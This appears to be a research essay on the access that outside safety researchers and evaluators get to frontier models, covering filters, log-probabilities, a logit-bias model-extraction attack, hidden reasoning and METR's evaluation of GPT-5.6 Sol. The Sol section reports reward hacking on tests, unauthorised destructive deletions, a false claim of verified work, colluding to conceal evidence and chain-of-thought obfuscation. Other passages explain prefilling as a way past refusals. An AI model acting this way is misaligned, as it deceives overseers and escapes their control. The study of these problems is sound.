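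Theory, forecasting and most coding need a strong model and uninterrupted access to it. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* ranked the public model, with Opus 4.8 as the fallback, first on every coding benchmark where it had a score. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports scores of 35.03% for the newer model and 32.10% for Opus 5 on five autonomous AI research and development tasks. A researcher whom the filters switch to Opus 5 for this kind of work may lose fairly little.

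Interruptions are more disruptive when no fallback model takes over. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a fallback model took over from Fable 5.1 on 23 of 267 tasks. When Vals AI counted those 23 as failures, the score fell from 85.02% to 79.03%, so the weaker fallback models had solved about 16 of them. Even work that needs no harmful output can trigger the filters, as the Forethought researcher found.

### What researchers asked for in 2023

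Researchers outside the companies already had too little access before these filters existed, but they mostly complained about other things. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, interviewed 12 AI researchers and examined how 66 safety papers had obtained their models. Of the 37 papers from private firms, 26 used only models that the firm or its researchers had built. Of the 18 papers by academics, 10 used only open-source models and 5 used only models accessed through an API.

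The type of access researchers used depended on the type of research. None of the 19 alignment papers relied on an API, and almost three-quarters involved fine-tuning. Most of the papers that used an API were evaluations, because that work mainly required sending prompts and reading replies. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how a model works internally, needed the most access, including the ability to view and alter activations.

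Seven interviewees, all academics, said access determined which projects they took on. One, who was studying how models behave after fine-tuning, said they "basically won't be able to do the project" without a practical way to fine-tune. The largest open-source models were too expensive and complicated for this researcher to fine-tune, and others found that the open-source models they could run lacked the abilities they wanted to study. Eight interviewees said their results were hard to explain because they knew too little about how the companies had trained the available models.

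Bucknall and Trager recommended a separate research API with fine-tuning, token probabilities, stable versions and more information about each model. Their sample of papers leans towards industry because they started with papers from five AI organisations and added papers that cited those. Their list of access types doesn't include the ability to turn off filters. The closest entry is a "model family", a set of related versions that might differ in their fine-tuning. In 2023 they judged that sending prompts was enough for many evaluations, but this is less true now that the response may come from a filter instead of the model.

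### Three levels of access for evaluators

By January 2026, safeguards had become part of the definition of access. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels for outsiders who evaluate dangerous capabilities, each of which includes everything in the level below:

- Access Level 1 is for minor updates and low-risk models. Evaluators send prompts and read replies, but they also get helpful-only versions, snapshots from training, the full chain of thought and a switch for the classifiers.
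- Access Level 2 is for significant jumps in capability. It adds unfiltered fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over how the model picks its next token, and the classifiers' responses.
- Access Level 3 is for the largest jumps, or for cases where the decision to release depends on the results. It adds activations, fine-tuning towards an objective the evaluator defines, and direct testing of the classifiers.

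An ordinary customer falls well below the lowest level, and rate limits may prevent them from running enough trials to get a statistically reliable result.

The first two levels give evaluators at least 20 working days and the third gives them longer. In practice, Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to the paper, companies could offer Level 2 today, because it is unlikely to pose significant security risks and existing technical and legal safeguards can probably contain any that remain. Level 3 is more speculative, because no outside evaluator is known to have had that kind of access to a closed model.

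The paper's levels are based on public information, so some evaluators may already have more access than it describes. The order of the levels also suits capability evaluation better than other safety research. For example, a researcher who builds misaligned models needs fine-tuning, which isn't available until Level 2, and may not need the helpful-only version available at Level 1.

### Reporting results with and without safeguards

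A few months before the safety-gap experiments, the FAR.AI team argued in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) that companies should publish results both for a model that refuses nothing ("pre-mitigation") and for one with its safeguards on ("post-mitigation"). Their main argument is that the right response to one result can depend on the other. If a model has dangerous abilities but refuses reliably, the company may be able to sell access to it but must protect the weights from theft. If a model refuses poorly but has no dangerous abilities, the company can release it now but has to improve the safeguards before releasing the next, more capable one.

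An evaluation of four models from 2024 illustrates this. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o scored similarly on knowledge of hazardous chemistry, with 70–75% accuracy, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with 10–15%. A capability score alone would have put the two models in the same category, although only GPT-4o had an obvious problem with its refusals. The compliance test had just 39 questions and the researchers had no pre-mitigation versions, so the results are better evidence for the method than for the safety of either model.

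Bowen and colleagues argue that a company should test a model's refusals even if the unrestricted, helpful-only version can't do anything dangerous, because the results show whether the safeguards will be ready when a later model is dangerous. This is their reply to the objection that a company needs only one good reason to call a model safe. They accept that a helpful-only version would be worth stealing, but they think companies can manage that risk with tight security. Their proposal is about misuse, and they concede that capability tests may reveal little about a model that deceives its evaluators.

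A different objection is that users experience the model's production behaviour. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* argues that a Fable 5 score taken without the classifiers describes a version the public can't use. For anyone deciding whether to build on Fable 5, a score that leaves out the refusals is misleading because they are part of the product.

But production behaviour depends on the harness (the software that lets a model act as an agent) and can change over time. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* reports that the model refused 49.3% of one biology benchmark in a harness called Pi and 16.8% in Claude Code. Opus 5 usually refused more often in Claude Code. Anthropic can also retune the classifiers at any time. Nobody can therefore reproduce a production score unless it is reported with the date, harness and fallback setting.

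The objection is a good reason to publish production results, but it doesn't justify leaving out results from the model without safeguards. An attacker with a working jailbreak or an employee who works with the safeguards off is using something closer to the unrestricted model. A government can't judge from a production score how bad either case might be. Vals AI's practice of scoring refusals both ways is a sensible minimum for outsiders, but even its higher score comes from a mixture of models. Outsiders can get the result without safeguards only if the company publishes its own tests or gives an evaluator the version it doesn't sell.

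## Log-probabilities, activations and other model data that APIs withhold

Even if Anthropic switched off every filter on Claude Fable for an outside researcher, the researcher would still have less access than an insider. The API would return mostly text, but some research depends on the thousands of numbers the model computes for each token. Companies also limit what customers can do to a model, such as starting its reply, adjusting how random its answers are, or training it further.

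### Logits and rare behaviour

A language model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, about 100,000 for GPT-4. At each step, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token. A formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

Suppose a vocabulary has only three tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0. Raising e to each logit gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by that total gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, which the system uses to pick one token at random. The log-probabilities are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41, each 2.41 lower than the corresponding logit. Someone who sees only the log-probabilities therefore knows the differences between the logits but not their actual values.

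Customers who get only text can see which token the system picked but not how likely the others were. This matters most when a behaviour is rare. Suppose an agent that has made a mistake must answer A to report it or B to hide it, and it answers B once in 10,000 times. If it faces this choice a million times a day, it will hide about 100 of those mistakes.

To measure this by sampling, a researcher runs the same prompt many times and counts the Bs. A million runs should produce about 100, with a standard error of about 10%. To get within 10% in 95% of attempts, the researcher needs nearly four million runs. After 10,000 runs there is still a 37% chance that B has never appeared.

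Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. A million 100-token replies to one prompt would therefore cost $4,000, plus the charge for the model's hidden reasoning, which can be much longer than the answer. With log-probabilities, one request may be enough. If B has a log-probability of −9.21, its probability is one in 10,000.

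The shortcut works best when a single token shows whether the behaviour occurred. For a longer string, the researcher can add up the log-probabilities of its tokens. For example, three tokens with probabilities of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.02 have a joint probability of one in 10,000. But a model can phrase a lie in thousands of ways, and the researcher can't add up the probabilities of all of them, so they still have to sample to measure open-ended behaviour.

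The shortcut helps even less with reasoning models. Once the model has written a chain of thought, the log-probability of B depends on that chain. Another run would produce a different chain, so the researcher has to average B's probability over many of them. This usually takes fewer runs than counting Bs, but it could still take a great many if most of the risk comes from a few unusual chains.

### How log-probabilities exposed part of a model

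The same data can reveal details of a model that its owner wants to keep secret. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used it to work out the size of several OpenAI models and to copy the last layer of two of them.

In its last step, a model multiplies the hidden vector, a list of numbers that summarises the text so far, by a matrix with one row for each token. This produces the logits, one for each token. The length of the hidden vector, called the hidden dimension, is much smaller than the vocabulary, so a model may compute 100,000 logits from a few thousand numbers.

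A toy model with four tokens and a hidden vector of two numbers shows why this leaks. The first two logits are those two numbers, the third is their sum, and the fourth is twice the first minus the second.

| Prompt | Hidden vector (secret) | Logits (visible) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3, 1 | 3, 1, 4, 5 |
| Second | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3, 0 |
| Third | 5, 0 | 5, 0, 5, 10 |

An observer who sees only the logits can notice that the third row is twice the first row minus the second. Further prompts will also give only linear combinations of the first two rows, so the observer can conclude that the hidden dimension is two.

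With a real model, the attacker sends random prompts until further lists of logits add nothing new. For Pythia-1.4B, an open-weight model, this happened after 2,048 lists, which matches its hidden dimension. Because of rounding errors, real lists are never exact mixtures of earlier ones, so Carlini and colleagues looked for a sharp drop in the singular values, which measure how much each independent direction contributes. Their estimate was within one of the true dimension for five of six open-weight models. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of 768, and traced the difference to the model, which effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

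Commercial APIs did not return full lists of logits. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens, but its logit bias setting let customers add a number to the logit of any token. The team added a large number to the logits of four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five alongside the token that was originally most likely. They then subtracted the number again and compared each of the four with the originally most likely token. Repeating this across the vocabulary gave them every logit, up to a constant.

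A safety researcher could use the same trick to find the probabilities of rare tokens. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.67 and token B has a probability of 0.0001, their logits differ by 8.8, and B will probably not appear in the top five. After the researcher adds 10 to B's logit, B leads by 1.2 and the API returns both tokens. The researcher can then subtract the 10 to recover the original difference and calculate B's probability.

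The team attacked five OpenAI models with the company's permission.

| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of copying the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

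OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were correct and asked the team not to publish the sizes of the two GPT-3.5 models. The copied layers matched the originals almost exactly, apart from an unknown linear transformation that the method cannot remove. The APIs for GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 were vulnerable too.

Extracting the last layer did little immediate harm. Carlini and colleagues knew of no practical consequence of learning it and no obvious way to reach deeper layers. But a model's hidden dimension often indicates its total size, which companies keep secret, and nobody had previously extracted exact parameters from a deployed language model.

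OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after the team warned them, either to prevent the attack or to make it more expensive. The paper describes several defences. A company could remove logit bias, but developers use it to control what a model writes. It could add noise to the logits, but that makes them less useful to everyone. It could also forbid requests that combine logit bias with log-probabilities, which together make the attack about ten times cheaper. OpenAI had already restricted a similar combination in 2023, when it stopped returning log-probabilities for the tokens in a customer's prompt. Researchers could previously use that option to find how likely a model was to write any text they supplied.

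The attack is a stronger reason to withhold logit bias than to withhold log-probabilities. Every version in the paper needs some form of logit bias, so a company that removes it blocks all the published versions, even if it still provides log-probabilities. Hiding only log-probabilities isn't enough, because one version works without them, using 3.7 requests per logit instead of 0.25. Carlini and colleagues warn that other settings, such as unrestricted control over randomness, might leak the same information.

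*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) describes the same leak, which a second team found independently, but concludes that the benefits to customers outweigh the harm to companies and that API practices do not need to change. Customers can use the leak to detect when a company has changed a model without announcing it, and auditors can use it as a signature to identify the model.

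*What do your logits know?* (2026) tested whether simple classifiers could infer, from a model's top logits, attributes that the query had not asked about. The classifiers did better than chance for many attributes, even with only the top 20 logits and as few as 100 data points. This possible leak gives companies another reason to be careful about releasing logits, but it also means that logits could give outside researchers a little of the information that activations hold.

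### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer

By late 2026, customers could get very little of this data from the leading models.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities | Not for GPT-6 Astra | No | Not for Gemini 3.x |
| Raw chain of thought | Encrypted only | Encrypted only | Encrypted only |
| Prefilling of replies | Apparently not (July) | Not on Fable 5.2 | Yes, on all Gemini models tested in July |
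| Fine-tuning | Recent users only, until January 2027 | None in the GPT-4o era | None on frontier models in the GPT-4o era |
| Activations | No | No | No |

According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, Astra returns no log-probabilities and doesn't let customers set its temperature, which controls how random its choices are. A user in the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* wrote that no OpenAI reasoning model had offered log-probabilities since o1-preview. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer reported getting them from those two models by turning reasoning off. Astra cannot run with reasoning off, so this workaround no longer works for the company's stronger models.

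Anthropic's API accepts requests from programs written for OpenAI's but ignores the log-probability and logit bias parameters, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*. The request succeeds and the log-probability field comes back empty, so an evaluator's script may seem to work while recording no log-probabilities.

Newer Claude models also have a setting called top-p fixed at 0.99. In its usual form, this limits each step to the most likely tokens that together make up 99% of the probability. In the example of the agent that hides its mistakes, A alone has more than 99%, so the API would never return B from that state. B could still appear after a chain of thought that made it likely. An outsider's test result would be accurate for public users, but staff who run the model with other settings could see a behaviour that the outsider had no way to sample.

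Google used to return log-probabilities but has stopped doing so for newer Gemini models. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a thread on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported getting them from Gemini 2.5 Flash but not from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash. The reply was that this was intended for all 3.x models.

Outsiders have clearly lost some access to fine-tuning. *AI labs can boost external safety research*, a list from when GPT-4o was current, records that OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and gave some academics access to fine-tune GPT-4. Anthropic offered no fine-tuning or deep access except to one researcher, and Google DeepMind offered none on its frontier models. Either company may have changed its policy since.

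OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers on 7 May 2026. Since 2 July it has also excluded organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days, and on 6 January 2027 it will stop accepting new jobs from everyone else. Eight days later it will shut down GPT-4o, including fine-tuned versions. Betley, Tan and colleagues used a fine-tuned GPT-4o for some of their main results on emergent misalignment. Nobody outside the company will be able to repeat those experiments on the original model unless OpenAI agrees to sell dedicated capacity. The team also used open-weight models, which remain available.

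### Reasoning that customers cannot read or edit

When Anthropic introduced extended thinking, it showed customers Claude's raw reasoning and argued that this made answers easier to understand and check. It now returns a summary at most. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, recent models return no reasoning text by default, and if a customer asks for the summary, a different model writes it. A researcher looking for signs of deception in Fable's reasoning therefore reads another model's paraphrase, which may leave out a revealing hesitation or odd phrase. METR is an exception, since OpenAI gave it GPT-5.6 Sol's raw chain of thought.

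Researchers often want to write part of a conversation themselves. One way is prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's reply. If the reply opens with "I have deleted the log file", the researcher can see whether the model goes on to admit a mistake or cover it up. Waiting for the model to delete the file by itself could take thousands of runs. Prefilling can also get past a refusal, because a model that has already begun to answer is more likely to continue.

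That last property also makes prefilling useful to attackers, who can open the reply with the start of a harmful answer. Fable 5.2 rejects any request that contains a prefilled reply, and Anthropic tells developers to put instructions in the system prompt instead. An instruction is a poor replacement in an experiment because it reveals what the researcher wants, while a prefilled sentence looks like something the model has already written.

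Anthropic has also limited edits to earlier parts of a conversation. When a customer sends Fable 5.2's encrypted reasoning back with the next message, the API checks that everything before that reasoning is unchanged and returns an error if it is not. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* acknowledges that such edits have legitimate uses. Customers can choose to drop the affected reasoning and continue, but the model then loses access to it. This is a problem for a researcher who wants to change one detail halfway through a long agent task and see whether the model's plan changes, because removing the earlier reasoning may itself change the plan.

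Reproducing another team's experiment has become harder too. Fable 5.2's reasoning can be used only in the account that produced it or a linked one. If one university sends a saved transcript to another, the API drops the reasoning before the model receives it, so the second team runs a slightly different experiment. Mythos 5.2 has the same restrictions, so passing Anthropic's identity checks does not remove them.

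### Research that needs activations or gradients

Even log-probabilities describe only a model's output, whereas interpretability researchers study its activations. They might record activations while the model gives honest and dishonest answers, train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart, and test it on new answers. They can also change the activations. If they suspect that a model behaves well because it recognises a test, they can look for the pattern of activations that accompanies this recognition, suppress it, and run the test again. Apollo Research suspected this of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and ordinary queries cannot settle the question.

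Gradients measure how much an output would change if each input or weight changed slightly. An attacker with gradients can calculate which changes to a prompt look most likely to get past a model's refusals and try those first, while an attacker without them has to guess. Training also uses gradients to calculate how to adjust each weight.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) matches audit methods to the access each requires. Test sets and manual attacks need only queries, and some automated attacks also need token probabilities. Gradient-based attacks, interpretability and fine-tuning need much deeper access. Auditors also need the company's documents and data to check how it trained the model, because even full access to the weights does not show that.

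They first argue that a model has too many possible inputs for anyone to test more than a tiny share. Auditors have to choose inputs that seem relevant, so they tend to miss failures that depend on something unexpected. For example, a backdoor might make a model misbehave only when a particular phrase appears, and an auditor who never types that phrase will see a normal model.

Casper and colleagues also point out that someone who can only send queries cannot study the parts of a system separately, including its input and output filters. And if developers know the tests, they can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. This is especially serious for safety audits, because the developer has an interest in the result.

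*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for every audit. It argues that queries work on any kind of model, carry less risk than deeper access, and produce results that reflect how the system behaves in practice. This is compatible with the other paper, which is about what a thorough audit requires. But the last argument is weaker than it was in 2024, because the public system now varies with the account and the conversation. An auditor whose account has stricter filters will measure behavior that most users don't get.

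Neither argument establishes how many more flaws auditors would find in a frontier model if they had its activations. The case for deeper access is strongest for questions that auditors cannot answer by querying the model, such as whether it has hidden triggers or recognises tests. It is weaker for ordinary capability tests, where auditors may benefit more from a model without refusals and enough time to test it. Withholding activations also makes it harder to verify safeguards that rely on them. OpenAI monitors Astra's activations for harmful content, and outsiders without activations can test whether the monitor intervenes, but they cannot study what it responds to.

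### The companies' reasons

Anthropic's main stated reason for hiding reasoning is to prevent distillation. It says this happens on an industrial scale, sometimes through thousands of fake accounts, and that the copies can gain Claude's abilities without its safeguards. If that is right, protecting the reasoning also helps prevent misuse. The threat was real in 2026. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) showed that ordinary customers could recover hidden reasoning from all three companies' models. That reasoning sometimes contained hazardous information even when the visible answer was a refusal.

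These are good reasons to withhold raw reasoning from anonymous customers, but weaker reasons to refuse a known researcher who has signed a contract and whose requests the company can log. Such a researcher may need a few thousand transcripts, and the company can suspend the account if its use starts to look like data collection. The remaining risk is that transcripts leak from the researcher's computer, which the company could reduce by letting researchers read them only on the company's systems.

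The reasons for withdrawing log-probabilities are less clear. Neither OpenAI's changelog nor the reply on Google's forum gives a reason, so blaming the 2024 attack would be a guess. One technical obstacle is that log-probabilities for the hidden chain of thought would include the most likely tokens at each step, which anyone could use to reconstruct most of the reasoning. A company could avoid this by returning log-probabilities only for the visible answer. OpenAI's notice about fine-tuning also gives a timetable but no reason.

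Companies have sometimes argued that outsiders don't need deeper access. While lobbying on the EU AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Companies' own staff also use activations to study and monitor models, which is hard to reconcile with Google's claim.

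### Open-weight models as a substitute

Open-weight models are better for in-depth study than anything a company sells. Anyone who downloads one gets everything the APIs withhold: logits for the whole vocabulary, activations, gradients, the full chain of thought, and the freedom to prefill replies, edit conversation histories and fine-tune. The model also never changes or shuts down, so other researchers can repeat the work exactly.

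The first drawback is cost. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, estimated the hardware cost of running two of the strongest open-weight models at early 2025 prices. The 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 needs at least eight Nvidia H100 processors, which cost about $200,000, even with its weights stored at reduced precision. At the original precision, the cost is about $300,000. DeepSeek v3 needs $256,000 of hardware. These figures exclude servers and electricity.

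Fine-tuning all of Llama's weights takes 3.25 terabytes of memory, or about 41 H100s, which would cost roughly $1 million to buy. A short project costs far less, because researchers can rent processors by the hour and train only a small set of additional weights. Many academics can easily study the internals of small models, which run on a personal computer, but still struggle to study those of the largest open-weight models.

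The second drawback is that open-weight models trail the frontier by some months. Researchers can still do most of the work of developing a new kind of probe on an older model, but to find out whether Fable 5.2 hides its mistakes, they have to test Fable 5.2, because the answer depends on how Anthropic trained it. Similarly, Google DeepMind has released the weights of its Gemma models, along with tools for interpreting their activations, but a finding about Gemma may not hold for Gemini.

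General questions, such as whether fine-tuning on a narrow task makes models misbehave more widely, fall between these cases. Researchers can get some evidence about frontier models by testing whether the effect grows across open-weight models of increasing size, but trends do not always continue smoothly, as FAR.AI's safety-gap experiments showed. A lag of a few months is also more serious when abilities change quickly, since a behaviour may first appear in closed models, whose internals outsiders cannot inspect.

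### Running code on a model without copying it

Casper and colleagues describe an intermediate option that they call "de facto white-box" access. The researcher sends code to run on the company's computers and gets the results back, but cannot download the model. That code could calculate gradients, train a probe, suppress a pattern of activations or fine-tune a temporary copy. In principle, this allows every method that works with full access to the weights.

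The company would have to control what leaves its servers. The 2024 attack recovered the last layer only up to an unknown transformation because the attackers could not see the hidden vectors. A researcher who received both the hidden vectors and the logits could solve for that layer exactly, using about as many prompts as the model has hidden dimensions. Large collections of activations might also help a competitor train a copy of the model.

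The service could return finished results, such as a probe's accuracy or a test score, without releasing the raw activations. That would suit a researcher with a precise hypothesis. Exploratory work would be harder this way, because interpretability researchers often do not know what they are looking for until they have examined the data. Researchers doing such work may need to use the company's offices or a machine it controls, and the company would need staff to review what they take away.

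A researcher would also have to trust that the code ran on the same model that the public uses, which log-probabilities could help verify. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* proposes using a model's logits as its signature, so an auditor could compare the signatures of the research server's model and the public one. The company would first have to resume returning log-probabilities from its public API.

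## METR's evaluation of a safeguard-free GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR several things that it withholds from customers, so that METR could evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of GPT-6 Astra. METR (2026) published its findings on 26 June and listed what it had received:

- Sol's final checkpoint, meaning the last saved version of the model, through an API
- a "railfree" version, also through an API
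- Sol's raw chain of thought
- a guide for outside assessors on setting up the Codex harness
- updated answers to a questionnaire from the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026)

The public version of Sol has several safeguards besides its refusal training. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes activation classifiers and output scans like Astra's, along with automated systems that look for suspicious patterns across many conversations. Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, and OpenAI accepted that they would hinder some harmless users. METR did not specify which of these safeguards the railfree version lacked.

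METR's list does not include log-probabilities, activations or fine-tuning. The access it describes is close to Access Level 1, the lowest of the three levels on the scale Charnock and colleagues propose, but lacks that level's snapshots from earlier in training.

### How cheating changed the estimate

METR tested Sol on Time Horizon 1.1, a set of software tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the set has over 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, at which a model succeeds half the time. For example, a model that completes 90% of one-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 30% of sixteen-hour tasks has a horizon of eight hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out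 that this is not how long the model itself can keep running.

Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained code that exposed information about the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had evaluated with the same harness.

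The estimate of Sol's time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores those runs.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Runs dropped | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

A simplified example shows why the scoring matters. Suppose a model attempts ten sixteen-hour tasks, solves four honestly, fails two and cheats on four. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds 40% of the time and its horizon is probably below sixteen hours. If the evaluators drop the four cheating runs, it succeeds in four out of six, or 67%, and its horizon is probably above sixteen hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 80% and the horizon is even longer.

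All three methods can give misleading estimates. The standard method underestimates a model that could have solved a task honestly but found a shortcut first. Dropping the runs with cheating overestimates a model that cheats mostly on the tasks it finds hardest. It also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, which is why the interval for that estimate extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Cheating that METR failed to detect would count as success under every method, so even 11.3 hours could be too high.

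METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement of what Sol can do. According to Transformer, 11.3 hours, taken at face value, would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The 270-hour figure is nearly seven working weeks, far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

METR still concluded that Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. It did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research or met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. These judgements relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. They may well be right, but they are less independent than conclusions from METR's own measurements would have been.

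The difficulty has continued since Sol. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### What the special access could and could not settle

METR could have measured how much Sol's refusals lower its scores by comparing a railfree version with the final checkpoint, as the FAR.AI team did for Llama. However, METR did not report results by version or specify which version produced the three time-horizon estimates. The difference in scores may have been small, since most software tasks give a model little reason to refuse, but it could have been larger on tasks that resemble hacking.

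Removing refusals doesn't address the cheating problem, because a model that exploits a bug in the test isn't refusing anything. Comparing the two versions might have shown whether refusal training makes cheating more or less common. METR also thinks the prompts in its harness and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the measured rate may not carry over to other settings.

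The raw chain of thought was probably more useful. METR observed that Sol had substantial situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances, and that it reasoned about its test environment. OpenAI's tests also support the value of raw reasoning, because automated monitors with access to it detected misbehaviour substantially better than monitors with access only to the model's actions.

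Reading a model's reasoning helps less if the model can disguise it. To test whether Sol could do this, OpenAI gave it instructions about its chain of thought, such as avoiding certain words. Sol succeeded in 1.3% of cases where the reasoning was about 5,000 tokens long, up from 0.4% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. This low rate suggests that METR could mostly take Sol's reasoning at face value.

METR also received information about incidents inside OpenAI, which API access would not have revealed. In one case from the system card, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. When Sol couldn't find them, it picked three others without asking and ran a destructive clean-up on them. In another, Sol updated a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew it had not. OpenAI found that Sol took serious unauthorised actions more often than GPT-5.5,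 but that they remained rare.

METR found these incidents somewhat reassuring. OpenAI had caught and reported them, and had refrained from training the model against its chain of thought, since such training might have taught it to hide its intentions. METR reasoned that if OpenAI could catch this kind of misbehaviour, it would probably also catch worse kinds, such as systematic attempts to gain power.

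The argument is reasonable for a model that misbehaves as openly as Sol, but it assumes that worse misbehaviour would be about as visible. METR recognised this weakness and might become more worried if a later model misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. There were already signs of this in some of the incidents, which included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. According to METR, an ordinary pre-release evaluation cannot determine whether a model is evading its monitors, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

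### The terms of access

METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post before publication. Both organisations understood informally that OpenAI would check for confidential information and not judge the conclusions. METR reported that it changed no conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review.

Legally, though, OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". METR still called the arrangement an excellent step forward because it let both sides try out the practical side of outside evaluation before committing to formal oversight.

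METR takes no payment for this work, although it accepts model access and tokens from companies. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 published evaluation reports, 12 of which involved a partnership with the developer. The other three had no company involvement and covered open-weight models from DeepSeek and Qwen. METR's published evaluations of closed models have therefore depended on cooperation from the companies it evaluates.

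OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had described the company's general approach seven months earlier. By default, assessors get models that are public or ready for production. They get deeper access, such as helpful-only models, when an evaluation requires it. For GPT-5, groups that tested biology and cybersecurity had versions with and without safeguards, and several others could read the chain of thought directly. METR's access to Sol therefore followed an existing policy, though OpenAI decides when an evaluation requires deeper access.

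OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, and some decline. Payment never depends on the results.

The policy also describes how outsiders can contribute without running the most demanding tests. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI estimated the worst case by fine-tuning them to be as dangerous as possible. Few outside groups could have repeated that work, so OpenAI asked assessors to review its methods and results instead. They recommended changes, and OpenAI adopted some of them and published its reasons for rejecting the rest. This kind of review lets outsiders find flaws in a method, but they have to rely on the company's data.

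Excerpts from OpenAI's contracts show how the terms can restrict findings about safeguard-free versions more than findings about ordinary ones. One excerpt makes the outputs of "Non-Public Models" confidential. It defines these models as any, including particular versions and snapshots, that OpenAI has not released to the public by the proposed publication date. This definition stops covering a production model once it goes on sale, but continues to cover the safeguard-free version, which is never sold. If METR's agreement uses the same definition, OpenAI would keep control over the safeguard-free results after Sol's launch, while METR could publish whatever depended only on public information. Under another excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years for most information, but not for trade secrets.

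METR's next evaluation with a company, of Claude Opus 5.5, had different terms. METR (2026) published a summary of the work, which it did under an unpaid agreement, on 22 September. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text, which also appeared in Anthropic's system card. A right to edit gives a company more influence over the wording than a check for confidential details does. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers the company's August report, disclosed that Anthropic could veto the review's publication or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions. METR expected different terms for future work after Anthropic began giving one of METR's teams employee-like access, which Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators*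 (2026).

METR had API access for its capability tests of Opus 5.5 over ten business days, half the minimum that Charnock and colleagues propose. It used five tasks, including a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. It wanted to know whether the model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's AI research, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. Testing the model can help answer the first question, but the second concerns what happened inside Anthropic.

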